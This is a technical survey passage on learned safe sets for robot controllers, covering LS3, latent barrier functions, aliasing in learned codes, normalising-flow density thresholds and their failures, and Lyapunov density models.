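*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea behind SAVED to robots that observe only camera images. SAVED compares each planned state with every stored state, which becomes slow for large logs and works poorly on images. LS3 replaces this comparison with a classifier that takes the codes of a variational autoencoder as input. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that practical safe sets require "continuous approximations at the expense of maintaining theoretical guarantees".

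Training starts from recorded demonstrations that reach the goal and, in the simulated tasks, runs that break a limit. The encoder compresses each image, which consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, to a code $z$ of 32 numbers. Its loss for an image $s$ is

$$\|f_{\text{dec}}(z) - s\|^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{enc}}(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad \beta = 10^{-6}.$$

With $\beta$ this small, the Gaussian prior has almost no influence, so the model is close to a plain autoencoder. An ensemble of neural networks then learns the latent dynamics by predicting a distribution over the next code from the current code and action.

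The safe-set classifier $f_{\mathbb{S}}$ learns which codes belong to states on successful runs. A plain classifier would label every state on a failed run as unsafe, even if the run went wrong only much later. LS3 therefore trains towards the target

$$\max\{\,\mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathbb{S}],\ \gamma_{\mathbb{S}}\, f_{\mathbb{S}}(z_{t+1})\,\},$$

where $\mathbb{S}$ contains all states from successful runs so far. A state that leads to a probably safe state thus counts as probably safe itself. Suppose six of ten visits to some region belong to successful runs. A plain classifier would output about 0.6 there. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for the states that follow and $\gamma_{\mathbb{S}} = 0.9$, the four failed visits get the target 0.81 instead of 0, and the average rises to 0.92. Wilcox and colleagues used 0.9 for the two harder tasks and 0.3 for the others.

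This recursion resembles the one for the optimal safety value function, but it uses the next state in the log instead of the best next state that any action could reach. The learned set therefore reflects only what past controllers achieved. The recursion can also spread errors, since wrongly accepting a state as safe raises the targets of the states that lead to it.

Three more models take the codes as input. A goal classifier identifies the final states of successful runs, a constraint classifier estimates the probability that a state breaks a limit, and a value function estimates the reward after the plan ends.

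LS3 plans much as SAVED does, but with codes instead of states. It samples 1,000 action sequences, or 2,000 for the physical task, each three or five steps long. It simulates each sequence 20 times and refines the best tenth over five rounds. A plan must end in the safe set, and the estimated probability of breaking a limit can be at most 20% at each step. After every ten runs, or five on the physical robot, LS3 trains all models except the autoencoder on the enlarged data.

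If no sampled plan ends in the safe set, the planner enlarges the set by multiplying the classifier's cut-off by 0.8, then starts again. The initial cut-off is usually 0.8, so three reductions lower it to 0.41. The planner therefore keeps finding plans partly because the set grows until one ends inside it, which is a much weaker property than recursive feasibility.

### What LS3 achieved

The three simulated tasks were steering a point around an obstacle, reaching past a forbidden zone with a two-joint arm, and pushing three blocks forward without knocking them off a table. Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with:

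- SACfD, a reinforcement learning method that starts by copying the demonstrations and pays a penalty for violations;
- SACfD with a learned recovery policy;
- AWAC, which first learns from all the recorded data and then continues online;
- LS3 without its safe set.

The table gives the percentage of training runs that succeeded or broke a limit in the two harder simulated tasks, averaged over ten random seeds.

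| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACfD | 50.2 | 14.6 | 42.5 | 3.3 |
| SACfD with recovery policy | 47.3 | 14.2 | 46.6 | 5.4 |
| AWAC | 25.5 | 39.8 | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| LS3 without safe set | 73.6 | 24.7 | 36.6 | 12.2 |
| LS3 | 87.0 | 10.2 | 64.8 | 10.7 |

In the steering task, LS3 succeeded in 98.8% of runs and broke a limit in 0.5%. Without the safe set, these figures were 81.8% and 1.9%.

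The safe set clearly improved success in every task, but its effect on violations was less consistent. It more than halved them in steering and reaching, but the difference in pushing was well within the statistical error. Both SACfD variants had fewer violations than LS3 in pushing. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the variants' low success rates, since a robot that rarely gets near the blocks' final positions has few chances to push one off the table. This explanation is plausible, but a violation in one run out of ten is still far from safe.

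The physical task used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to guide a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. Across three seeds, LS3 soon outperformed its 420 demonstrations. Neither version of SACfD learned the task, and both violated the constraints more often than LS3.

LS3 also needs enough demonstrations. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, applied a similar procedure to three navigation tasks. The simplest needed at least 125 demonstrations, and a version in which the robot controls its acceleration failed however many were used. With too little data, the first runs fail, the classifier trained on those failures labels most states unsafe, and the safe set shrinks until the robot stays at its starting point.

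Their remedy, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the latest batch of runs when its results are poor. With this method, 25 demonstrations were enough for the simplest task and 125 for the acceleration task. The method assumes that the failures reflect an unskilled policy. If they came from infeasible states, the method would delete the evidence needed to correct false acceptances.

### Barrier functions on the codes

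A classifier can also cause trouble for a planner that follows gradients. Its output is almost flat far from an obstacle and changes abruptly close to it, so the planner gets little warning. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, replaced the classifier with a barrier function $B(z)$, which is positive on safe codes and negative on unsafe ones. Training pushes $B$ above 1 for collision-free configurations of a seven-joint arm and below −1 for collisions. It also asks that successive codes satisfy

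$$B(z_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha \Delta t)\, B(z_k),$$

so that one planning step uses up only a fraction of the remaining margin. The planner first takes a step towards the goal that ignores obstacles. If the step breaks this condition, the planner moves the new code along the gradient of $B$, by the distance that would restore the condition if $B$ were linear.

With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 classifier configurations. An independent geometric simulator checked every plan. With randomly placed obstacles of random size, the success rate fell to 33%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to the training transitions, which came from a planner that ignores obstacles and therefore visited different states than the corrected planner did.

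The labels record only whether a configuration collides, so the barrier outlines the constraint set. This set is close to the feasible set only if the arm moves slowly enough to stop anywhere. Other work also defines safety functions in latent spaces. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* searches for barrier certificates in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and several groups compute reachability inside learned world models.

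### Aliasing

All these methods are limited by *aliasing*, in which a feasible and an infeasible state have the same code. A better classifier cannot remove this limit, because any set in the latent space contains both states or neither. Including them falsely accepts the infeasible state, and excluding them falsely rejects the feasible one.

Sometimes an observation lacks the information needed to tell whether a state is safe. A single photograph taken 30 metres from the wall looks the same at 10 m/s, when the car can still stop, as at 20 m/s, when it cannot. LS3 avoids this problem in the reaching task by giving the encoder several successive frames. More frames do not always help. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot had to lift a pan off a hotplate before the wax in it overheated. A safety filter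 that used only a colour camera failed 85% of the time, while one that also used an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials. Using the infrared images only during training also improved safety, but led to more cautious behaviour.

In other cases the encoder discards information that the observation contains. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give the example of a cart that has to balance a pole and stay on a track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Two runs produce identical codes at every moment, yet one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The carts need opposite corrections, but a controller that receives only the codes must treat them alike. Checking the latent model's predictions doesn't reveal the problem, because the model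 predicts these codes perfectly.

Aliasing is harmless when the states that share a code are about equally safe. Mootz and colleagues define the *fiber defect* as the largest amount by which the true safety margin can fall below that of a reference state with the same code. A barrier function can still protect the real system if it includes an extra margin for this defect and another for errors in the latent dynamics. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) had already given conditions under which a latent barrier function keeps the original system safe.

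Two continuous codes almost never coincide, so measuring aliasing on real data requires treating nearby codes as the same. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar codes and actions into cells and count the safe transitions that share a cell with a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least these safe transitions to avoid accepting any recorded hazard.

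Researchers tested three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid a block visible only in the camera images. None was a variational autoencoder, and the encoders of the two world models learned mainly to predict the next latent code. Each safety filter used a trained classifier, set to accept about 2% of hazards as safe.

| Encoder | Safe transitions in a cell with a hazard | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
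|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's codes barely changed when the block moved, so its filter could not react to the block. The filter still met the 2% target by refusing many safe actions and catching most collisions with walls, which shows that an average error rate can hide a failure on one kind of obstacle. The exact shares in the table's first column depend on cell size, but the separate encoder also did best with larger and smaller cells. However, it allowed wall contacts in 6% of episodes, compared with at most 1% for the other two. The results come from a single simulated environment.

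### Longer codes

A longer code can separate more states, but each code value then occurs less often. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) measured this trade-off in language models rather than robots. Its controller decides whether a model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller reads a few on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's internal activity with a small number of active features.

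Li and Shen compared the lowest loss any controller could achieve from these features with the lowest achievable from full information. The difference is the loss due to the missing information, which controller training cannot remove. The table covers two separately trained autoencoders and 96 situations in policy areas that the fitting data did not include. Human raters scored the responses, and the loss ranges from 0 to 1.

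| Features in the code | Situations that share a code | Situations with a code absent from the fitting data | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.133–0.148 |
| 4 | 98% | 0–2% | 0.097–0.130 |
| 8 | 77–96% | 34–60% | 0.051–0.093 |
| 16 | 28–63% | 99% | 0.002–0.028 |
| 32 | 7–10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 64 | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Two situations can share a code without conflict if they call for the same response, but some collisions were serious. With two features, a request for help with an acknowledgement and a meeting had the same code as a request for fabricated documents. The best response was to help with the first request and refuse the second.

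With 32 features, hardly any situations share a code, but none of the codes occurred in the fitting data. Despite the zeros in the last two rows, a controller would therefore have had no examples from which to learn the right response to each code. Continuous codes reduce this problem only if nearby codes require similar decisions, so that a classifier can generalise from one to another.

Checking pairs of states is not enough to rule out a conflict. Suppose three driving situations share a latent code. Braking or steering left is safe in the first, braking or steering right in the second, and steering left or right in the third. Each pair has a safe action in common, but no action is safe in all three. Li and Shen prove that with $m$ available actions, every smallest conflicting group contains at most $m$ states.

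### Why training neglects the boundary

The training loss is an average over the data, in which boundary states are usually rare. If they make up 50 of 10,000 states, as in the earlier example of hard stops, a reconstruction error of 1 on each of them adds only 0.005 to the average. Reconstructing all 50 perfectly would therefore lower the loss no more than reducing the error on each of the other states by about 0.005. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where maximising the expected return can yield policies that do poorly in rare states from which safety is still possible.

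The Gaussian prior makes this problem worse. Common states tend to occupy the centre of the latent space, so a rare state may get a distinct code only further out, where the Kullback-Leibler penalty is larger. Unless better reconstruction outweighs the extra penalty, training favours giving the rare state almost the same code as a common neighbour, which may lie on the other side of the boundary.

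Lowering $\beta$, as in LS3, makes distinct codes cheaper but still lets common states dominate the reconstruction error. Ravula and Ramesh instead treat reconstruction as a constraint. Their loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) - 0.0008)\big],$$

and the weight $\lambda$ grows for as long as the error exceeds the threshold. This stops the prior from overriding accuracy, although a few badly reconstructed states may still have little effect on the average. They also add extra samples near obstacle surfaces, but to the barrier's training data. Such samples sharpen the boundary between codes and cannot separate states that the encoder has already merged.

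Oversampling boundary states while training the encoder compensates for their rarity. In the example, drawing the 50 boundary states 20 times as often raises their share from 0.5% to about 9%. Oversampling does not help if the difference that matters covers only a few pixels.

Adding a safety term to the loss can help with small differences too. In the cart experiments of *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues required that a linear map be able to recover the cart's position from the code. The median estimated fiber defect fell from 0.803 to 0.032, and the controller imitated its expert just as well. But those encoders received the true state, and the safety term had ten times the weight of the other terms. In the maze, where the encoder received images and the safety term had a weight of one, adding it changed little.

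A separate safety encoder worked better in the maze because it did not also have to serve the planner. It requires a second network and labelled hazards, and its training rewards preserving only information that helps predict those labels. It may need retraining if the limits change.

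## Normalising flows and safe sets from densities

A normalising flow's map between states and codes is invertible, so it cannot merge a feasible and an infeasible state into one code, as an encoder can. Engineers can train a flow on logged safe states and use it to define a learned safe set in two ways.

### Density sets and latent balls

Let $x = T(z)$ be the trained flow, where the code $z$ follows a standard Gaussian. One option is to keep the states whose density reaches a threshold $\tau$. The other is to keep the image of a ball of radius $r$ in the latent space:

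$$S_\tau = \{x : \log p_X(x) \ge \tau\}, \qquad B_r = \{T(z) : \|z\| \le r\}.$$

For a state with $n$ variables, the change-of-variables formula becomes

$$\log p_X(x) = -\tfrac12 \|z\|^2 - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\right| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

If the determinant is the same everywhere, the density depends only on $\|z\|$, and each density set is also the image of a ball. Otherwise, the density also depends on how much the map stretches space around $z$, and the two sets generally differ. They can still coincide, for example when the determinant depends only on $\|z\|$ and grows with it.

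In two dimensions, the ball of radius $r$ contains a share $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$ of a standard Gaussian's probability, so a radius of 2.45 gives 95%. The flow moves probability along with the points, so the image of the ball also contains 95% of the model's probability. The radius must grow with the dimension, because in twelve dimensions a radius of 2.45 gives only 8%, and 95% requires a radius of 4.59.

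Suppose a flow trained on a log of braking cars has learned the map

$$d = 40\,e^{z_1/2}, \qquad v = 10 + 2 z_2.$$

Its determinant is $20\,e^{z_1/2} \times 2$, which equals $d$. The density of a state is therefore the Gaussian density of its code divided by the state's distance to the wall. If two states have equally unusual codes, the one closer to the wall has the higher density. Completing the square shows that the density set is the image of a disc centred at $z_1 = -\tfrac12$ instead of at the origin. The disc needs a radius of 2.59 to hold 95% of the probability.

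At 10 m/s, the latent ball accepts distances of 11.8 to 136 metres from the wall, and the density set accepts 8.5 to 114 metres. A car needs 10 metres to stop at this speed, so the density set includes cars that will crash. The latent ball happens to avoid this error here, but at 13 m/s it accepts a car that is 15.2 metres from the wall and needs 16.9 metres to stop.

The latent ball is practical because its boundary has a simple formula and any code drawn from the ball yields a state in the set. The simple formula also helps when engineers try to prove that a set is invariant. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (2026) writes each operation of a trained flow as a constraint so that an optimiser can work directly with the set the flow defines.

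### Dependence on coordinates

The density set changes if the engineer describes the same states with different variables. In the example, replacing $d$ with $\log d$ makes the map linear and the determinant constant, so the density set becomes the latent ball. A car 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s is then outside the set, although it was inside when the variable was $d$. Changing units does not alter the set, because it multiplies every density by the same factor and so preserves the ranking of states.

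Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this dependence has almost no limit. Given a positive density and nearly any positive score, they construct an invertible change of coordinates in which the density of every point equals its score. The construction alters a single coordinate, stretching it where the density should fall and compressing it where the density should rise, and it works in any number of dimensions. The result assumes that the model's density exactly matches the true one, so neither better training nor more data would help.

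The latent ball has a similar problem. Le Lan and Dinh also show that in two or more dimensions, one can rearrange the points of a distribution so that two chosen points exchange densities while the distribution stays the same. Rearranging the latent Gaussian in this way shows that two flows can assign identical densities to all states even though only one of them places a given state inside its latent ball, so likelihood training does not favour either flow.

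A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The second density has to describe the states the safe set should exclude, so the engineer needs data from unsafe states or a guess at how those states are distributed. A classifier trained on safe and unsafe states estimates such a ratio.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold $\tau$ is usually a quantile of the log-density of recorded safe states, set so that the least likely 5% fall below it. If new states come from the same distribution, about 5% of them will fall outside the safe set. Computing the quantile on states held out from training is better, because models tend to overfit their training data slightly.

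When every logged state is feasible, the quantile controls the rate of false rejections on similar data. Even a 5% rate may be too high for a controller that checks every step. If rejections were independent, a run of 100 steps would have a 99.4% chance of at least one. Consecutive states resemble each other, so the real probability is lower, but a filter may still intervene in many safe runs.

Like the cut-off on reconstruction error, the quantile gives no information about false acceptances. In the braking example, the threshold would have to exclude about 22% of the states, instead of 5%, for the density set to contain only feasible ones. Finding this figure requires knowing the boundary $d = v^2/10$, which the learned set was supposed to approximate.

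Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove more generally that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with exactly the same values on the training points but arbitrarily high values at any finite list of other points. Both densities have the same training likelihood and the same quantile threshold, but the safe set from the second can include every infeasible state on the list. Which of the two a flow learns therefore depends only on its architecture and training procedure.

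### Bridges between separate regions

A continuous map sends connected regions to connected regions, so the image of a latent ball is connected. This is a problem when the safe states form separate regions. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle about 1 metre to its left or right, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres on each side. If the image of a latent ball covers the safe states on both sides, it also includes a path between them through the obstacle.

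A density set can have several separate pieces only if the flow stretches the space between them enough. At the centre of the obstacle, the density of the robot's position is about 0.0005 per metre. The latent Gaussian has a density of 0.399 at its centre, so a symmetric flow must stretch distances there by a factor of 745, compared with 0.4 near the middle of each group. If the network can stretch distances by a factor of at most 100, the density at the obstacle will be at least seven times too high. The latent ball will include this low-density region between the groups, although a density threshold may still exclude it.

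Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) formalised this observation as a theorem in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. If the latent distribution and the data occupy regions with different numbers of pieces or holes, a flow can approximate the data arbitrarily well only if the factor by which it stretches or shrinks distances grows without bound. Very large factors make the inverse map, and therefore the computed density, numerically unreliable. In a test on two-dimensional data, a ten-layer flow visibly assigned probability to the gaps in the data, while a 100-layer flow assigned less.

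To fix this, they replace the single map with a continuous family of maps and pick one at random, with probabilities that depend on the latent code. A ten-layer version fitted the data better than the 100-layer flow, but its density can no longer be computed exactly and has to be estimated by sampling.

Newer models still have this limit. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) found thin bridges between separate groups, and *Twist Flow for Inverse Problems* (2026) proves that direct conditional flows, which take an additional input, have the same problem. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) extends the argument to flow matching and some diffusion models, which transform noise into data by following a differential equation. It warns that the bridges may represent physically forbidden states.

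The more practical remedies start from several latent regions. *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives each class of data its own part of the latent distribution and demonstrates the method on a real robot. *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) takes the union of several flows, each with its own latent region. Both approaches can separate the left-hand passages from the right-hand ones, but they would not help with the braking car, because its feasible set is a single region.

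### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Flows can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set, a well-known failure that variational autoencoders share. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks, and scored pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A density threshold that accepts most of the photographs would accept nearly all the house numbers too.

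A model that predicts images pixel by pixel failed in the same way, and averaging five flows did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues also examined the two terms of the flow's likelihood separately. The latent term was slightly lower for the house numbers, as expected, but the determinant term was high enough to make their total likelihood higher. Ignoring the determinant, as the latent ball does, may not solve this problem, because a flow with a constant determinant, for which the two kinds of set coincide, also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs.

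Nalisnick et al. concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because its pixel values have about the same mean but vary less. Even a perfect model of a physical system can likewise assign higher densities to unfamiliar states than to familiar ones. Suppose the familiar states follow a standard Gaussian, and the unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with the same mean but half the standard deviation. In two dimensions, a random unfamiliar state has a higher density than a random familiar one 80% of the time, and in twelve dimensions 99% of the time. Sensors stuck at their average readings could produce such unfamiliar states.

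Kirichenko and colleagues found a second cause in the coupling layers, which transform one part of an image using the other part. The layers learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, and these predictions work as well on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. When they trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels, the unfamiliar images had lower likelihoods on average than the familiar ones.

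### Typicality tests and newer flows

In high dimensions, the states with the highest density are not typical ones. A twelve-dimensional standard Gaussian has its highest density at the centre, but only about one sample in 70,000 lies within a distance of 1 from it. A *typicality test* therefore rejects states whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. It accepts $x$ if

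$$\big|-\log p_X(x) - H\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p_X$ over familiar data.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared the two tests on ten pairs of image collections. The table gives the AUROC for five of these pairs. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image gets a better score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column is for a score that uses a pretrained image network instead of a flow, and measures only how closely an image resembles the training images.

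| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | House numbers | 0.03 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Photographs of objects | Celebrity faces | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| House numbers | Photographs of objects | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

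The typicality test fixed the best-known failures but made two other results worse. Kim and Yoon's own method adds more noise to images that resemble the training data less, then scores the noisy image with the flow. It reached at least 0.92 on all ten pairs. But it did about as well when the flow received only the noise, and the similarity score alone was just as good. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the pretrained network.

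Other recent results are mixed. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from combining a typicality test with a newer likelihood model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that typicality has "very similar pathologies" to density, and finds that models that assign higher likelihood to familiar test data are not consistently better at detecting unfamiliar data. Flows have improved as image generators since 2025. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that a transformer-based design called TarFlow revived interest in them that year. But *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the likelihood failure as unsolved and examines parts of a flow separately. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) replaces likelihood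 with a test of whether an input's latent code looks like a sample from the Gaussian.

### From images to physical states

A robot's state usually has far fewer variables than an image, and likelihood works better on such data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested flows on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 variables. The likelihood from NICE, an early flow with a constant Jacobian determinant, had an AUROC below 0.5 on only one dataset. Its average AUROC of 0.86 was the best of 14 methods, and it also beat the typicality test. NICE outperformed the more flexible RealNVP. Because NICE's determinant is constant, a density threshold and a latent ball give the same safe set.

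These results are encouraging for physical systems, but they have limitations. An AUROC of 0.86 means that in about one in seven pairs of a normal point and an anomaly, the anomaly is scored as more normal. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its average score on these same datasets, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. None of the anomalies were infeasible states, which may differ from feasible ones by only a metre or two.

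Reducing the dimension does not always fix the failure either. When Kim and colleagues compressed images to 1,024 independent components, the AUROC for one difficult pair was 0.08. With 30 components it rose to 0.35, which is still worse than random guessing.

The relationships between the variables also matter. Kim and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each dataset occupies. The flow was not among the best two methods on 28 datasets, and 82% of these occupied fewer than half of their nominal dimensions. Logs from a controlled system can easily occupy fewer dimensions than they have variables, because the controller ties the variables together. The timid driver's states, for example, all lie on the curve $d = v^2/5$. A flow can increase their likelihood without limit by concentrating probability ever closer to that curve, so the learned density depends on the noise in the log and on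 when training stops.

### Flow density on robots

Several robot monitors now use a flow's density as a warning signal. *RC-NF* (2026) scores the motion of the object a robot arm is handling, given the arm's state and task. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) uses a flow over actions to find robots in a swarm that behave abnormally.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) fits a flow to latent codes recorded during normal operation and raises an alarm when the density of the current code is low. It compares this method with a model that predicts the normal trajectory and measures the deviation from it. The flow detected 87.2% of failures, but the predictor did as well or better on scores that also count false alarms. The predictor was also more stable. The quality of the flow's boundary depended strongly on the training run, so two flows trained on the same log may give an engineer noticeably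 different safe sets.

### Frequency and feasibility

A high density only means that the log contains many similar states. Some algorithms therefore use density to find unfamiliar states worth exploring. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (Ghugare and Eysenbach, 2025) describes a method that draws a batch of previously visited states and sends the robot to the one with the lowest density, because the robot has visited that region least.

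The braking example shows that high density under the flow is neither sufficient nor necessary for feasibility. At 10 m/s, a car 9 metres from the wall cannot stop in time, while a car 150 metres away can stop with 140 metres to spare. Yet the first state has about six times the density of the second, so any threshold on the density alone that accepts the car that can stop also accepts the one that cannot. Lyapunov density models address this weakness by combining the density with the dynamics.

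## Using the dynamics to turn a density into an invariant set

A density threshold tests each state separately, so it can accept a state from which every trajectory leaves the data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) instead scores a state and action by the lowest data density the system will meet from then on, assuming later actions keep that minimum as high as possible. The states that pass a threshold on this score form a control-invariant set.

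### A density threshold looks only one step ahead

Suppose a controller may only use state-action pairs whose density in the log is at least 0.1. In its current state it has two actions. Action 1 has density 0.3 but leads to a state whose only action has density 0.01. Action 2 has density 0.2 and leads to a loop in which every action has density 0.25.

| | Density now | Density afterwards | Lowest density from now on |
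|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The density test allows both actions. A controller that prefers familiar actions would choose action 1 and have no allowed action one step later. A test on the lowest future density allows only action 2.

### Definition and guarantee

Let $P(x,u)$ be the density of state-action pairs in the log and $E(x,u) = -\log P(x,u)$, so that rare pairs have high values. A continuous function $G(x,u)$ is a *Lyapunov density model* if two conditions hold for every pair:

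1. Some next action $u'$ satisfies $G(f(x,u),u') \le G(x,u)$.
2. $G(x,u) \ge E(x,u)$.

The first condition comes from control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller can hold a system near a resting point. These functions assign an energy to each state, and every state has some action that keeps the energy from rising. The second condition relates the energy to the data.

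Kang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.3 that, for any density $c$, the system can stay forever in the set

$$\mathcal{G}_c = \{(x,u) : G(x,u) \le -\log c\},$$

and that every pair in this set has density at least $c$. The proof is short. If a pair is in the set, the first condition gives a next action for which $G$ is still at most $-\log c$, so the next pair is in the set too. Repeating the argument covers all later steps. The second condition gives $E \le G \le -\log c$, and therefore $P \ge c$. The states with at least one action in $\mathcal{G}_c$ form a control-invariant set.

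Many functions satisfy both conditions. A constant larger than every value of $E$ does, but it is useless because each of its sets contains either every pair or none. The most permissive choice is

$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ E(x_t,u_t),$$

the smallest worst-case negative log density that any sequence of later actions can achieve. If this function is continuous, each of its sets is the largest one in which the system can stay at density $c$ or above. In the example, $G$ is 4.61 for action 1 and 1.61 for action 2, and the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to 2.30.

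An algorithm can compute this function by starting from $G = E$ and repeating the backup

$$G(x,u) \leftarrow \max\{E(x,u),\ \min_{u'} \gamma\, G(f(x,u),u')\}.$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 1, $G$ after $k$ rounds is the best achievable worst value over the next $k$ steps. It never decreases from one round to the next, and with finitely many actions it converges to the closed form. In the example, one round raises $G$ for action 1 from 1.20 to 4.61 and leaves it unchanged for action 2.

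### What the log has to contain

For the flow in the earlier braking example, the new score is higher for the car that can stop than for the one that cannot, because the second car is bound to reach the wall, where the density falls to zero.

However, that flow describes cars moving at 10 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. A car that stays in front of the wall forever must eventually stop, and zero speed is five standard deviations below the average. Even the best trajectory therefore reaches a density about 270,000 times below the peak, so the invariant set is empty at any ordinary threshold. The log needs to include states where the system can remain, such as those of parked cars.

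Kang and colleagues show a milder version with a two-dimensional linear system that spirals outwards without control. With data from random actions, the invariant set at a high density shrank to a small region around the centre. With data from a noisy stabilising controller, it kept most of the dense region. Computing both sets on a grid of about four million points took around a minute.

### Longer plans do not fix a density constraint

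Checking the density of every step in a longer plan can fail, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density exactly. For each planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a data distribution on which this check fails.

In the construction for a horizon of four steps, a player starts at 0 on a number line. Each action adds a whole number to the position and earns that number as a reward. In half of the data, the player moves left one step at a time to −4 and stays there. In the other half, the player moves right one step at a time to 4 and then takes one of 100 random actions. Each of those 100 actions has density 0.001, and every other state-action pair in the data has density 0.1.

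A planner with a density threshold of 0.1 finds two four-step plans, one to the right with a reward of 4 and one to the left with a reward of −4. It chooses the first and steps right to position 1. The only familiar action there leads further right, so every four-step plan now includes an action at position 4, where all densities are below the threshold. The planner therefore has no solution at the second step, although it had one at the first, and recursive feasibility fails.

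The Lyapunov density model assigns the first step to the right a lowest future density of 0.001, which rules that step out. The player instead goes left and can stay at −4 forever, where the density is 0.1, but earns a lower reward.

A five-step horizon would avoid this trap, but it would fail if there were one more familiar step on the right. A long enough horizon can work for a given system, as it does for the braking car. But planners that use learned models often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, because longer plans take more computation and accumulate prediction errors.

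### Training from a log

The exact backup needs the dynamics $f$ and a minimum over all actions. The practical algorithm replaces both with logged transitions and neural networks:

1. A normalising flow learns $E$ from the logged state-action pairs.
2. One network represents $G$, and a second, the policy $\pi$, learns to choose the action with the lowest $G$. For a logged transition from $x$ to $x'$, the training target for $G(x,u)$ is $\max\{E(x,u),\ \gamma\, G(x',\pi(x'))\}$. This arrangement of two networks is an *actor-critic* method, a standard design in reinforcement learning.
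3. A conservative penalty raises $G$ for actions that do not come from the log.

The policy searches for low values of $G$, but the log has no data on most actions. Without the penalty, the search would tend to find false acceptances, which are actions for which the network's output is too low. The penalty raises $G$ for random actions and for the policy's own choices, while the training targets counteract this increase for logged pairs. Kang and colleagues also train two copies of $G$ and use the higher value in the target.

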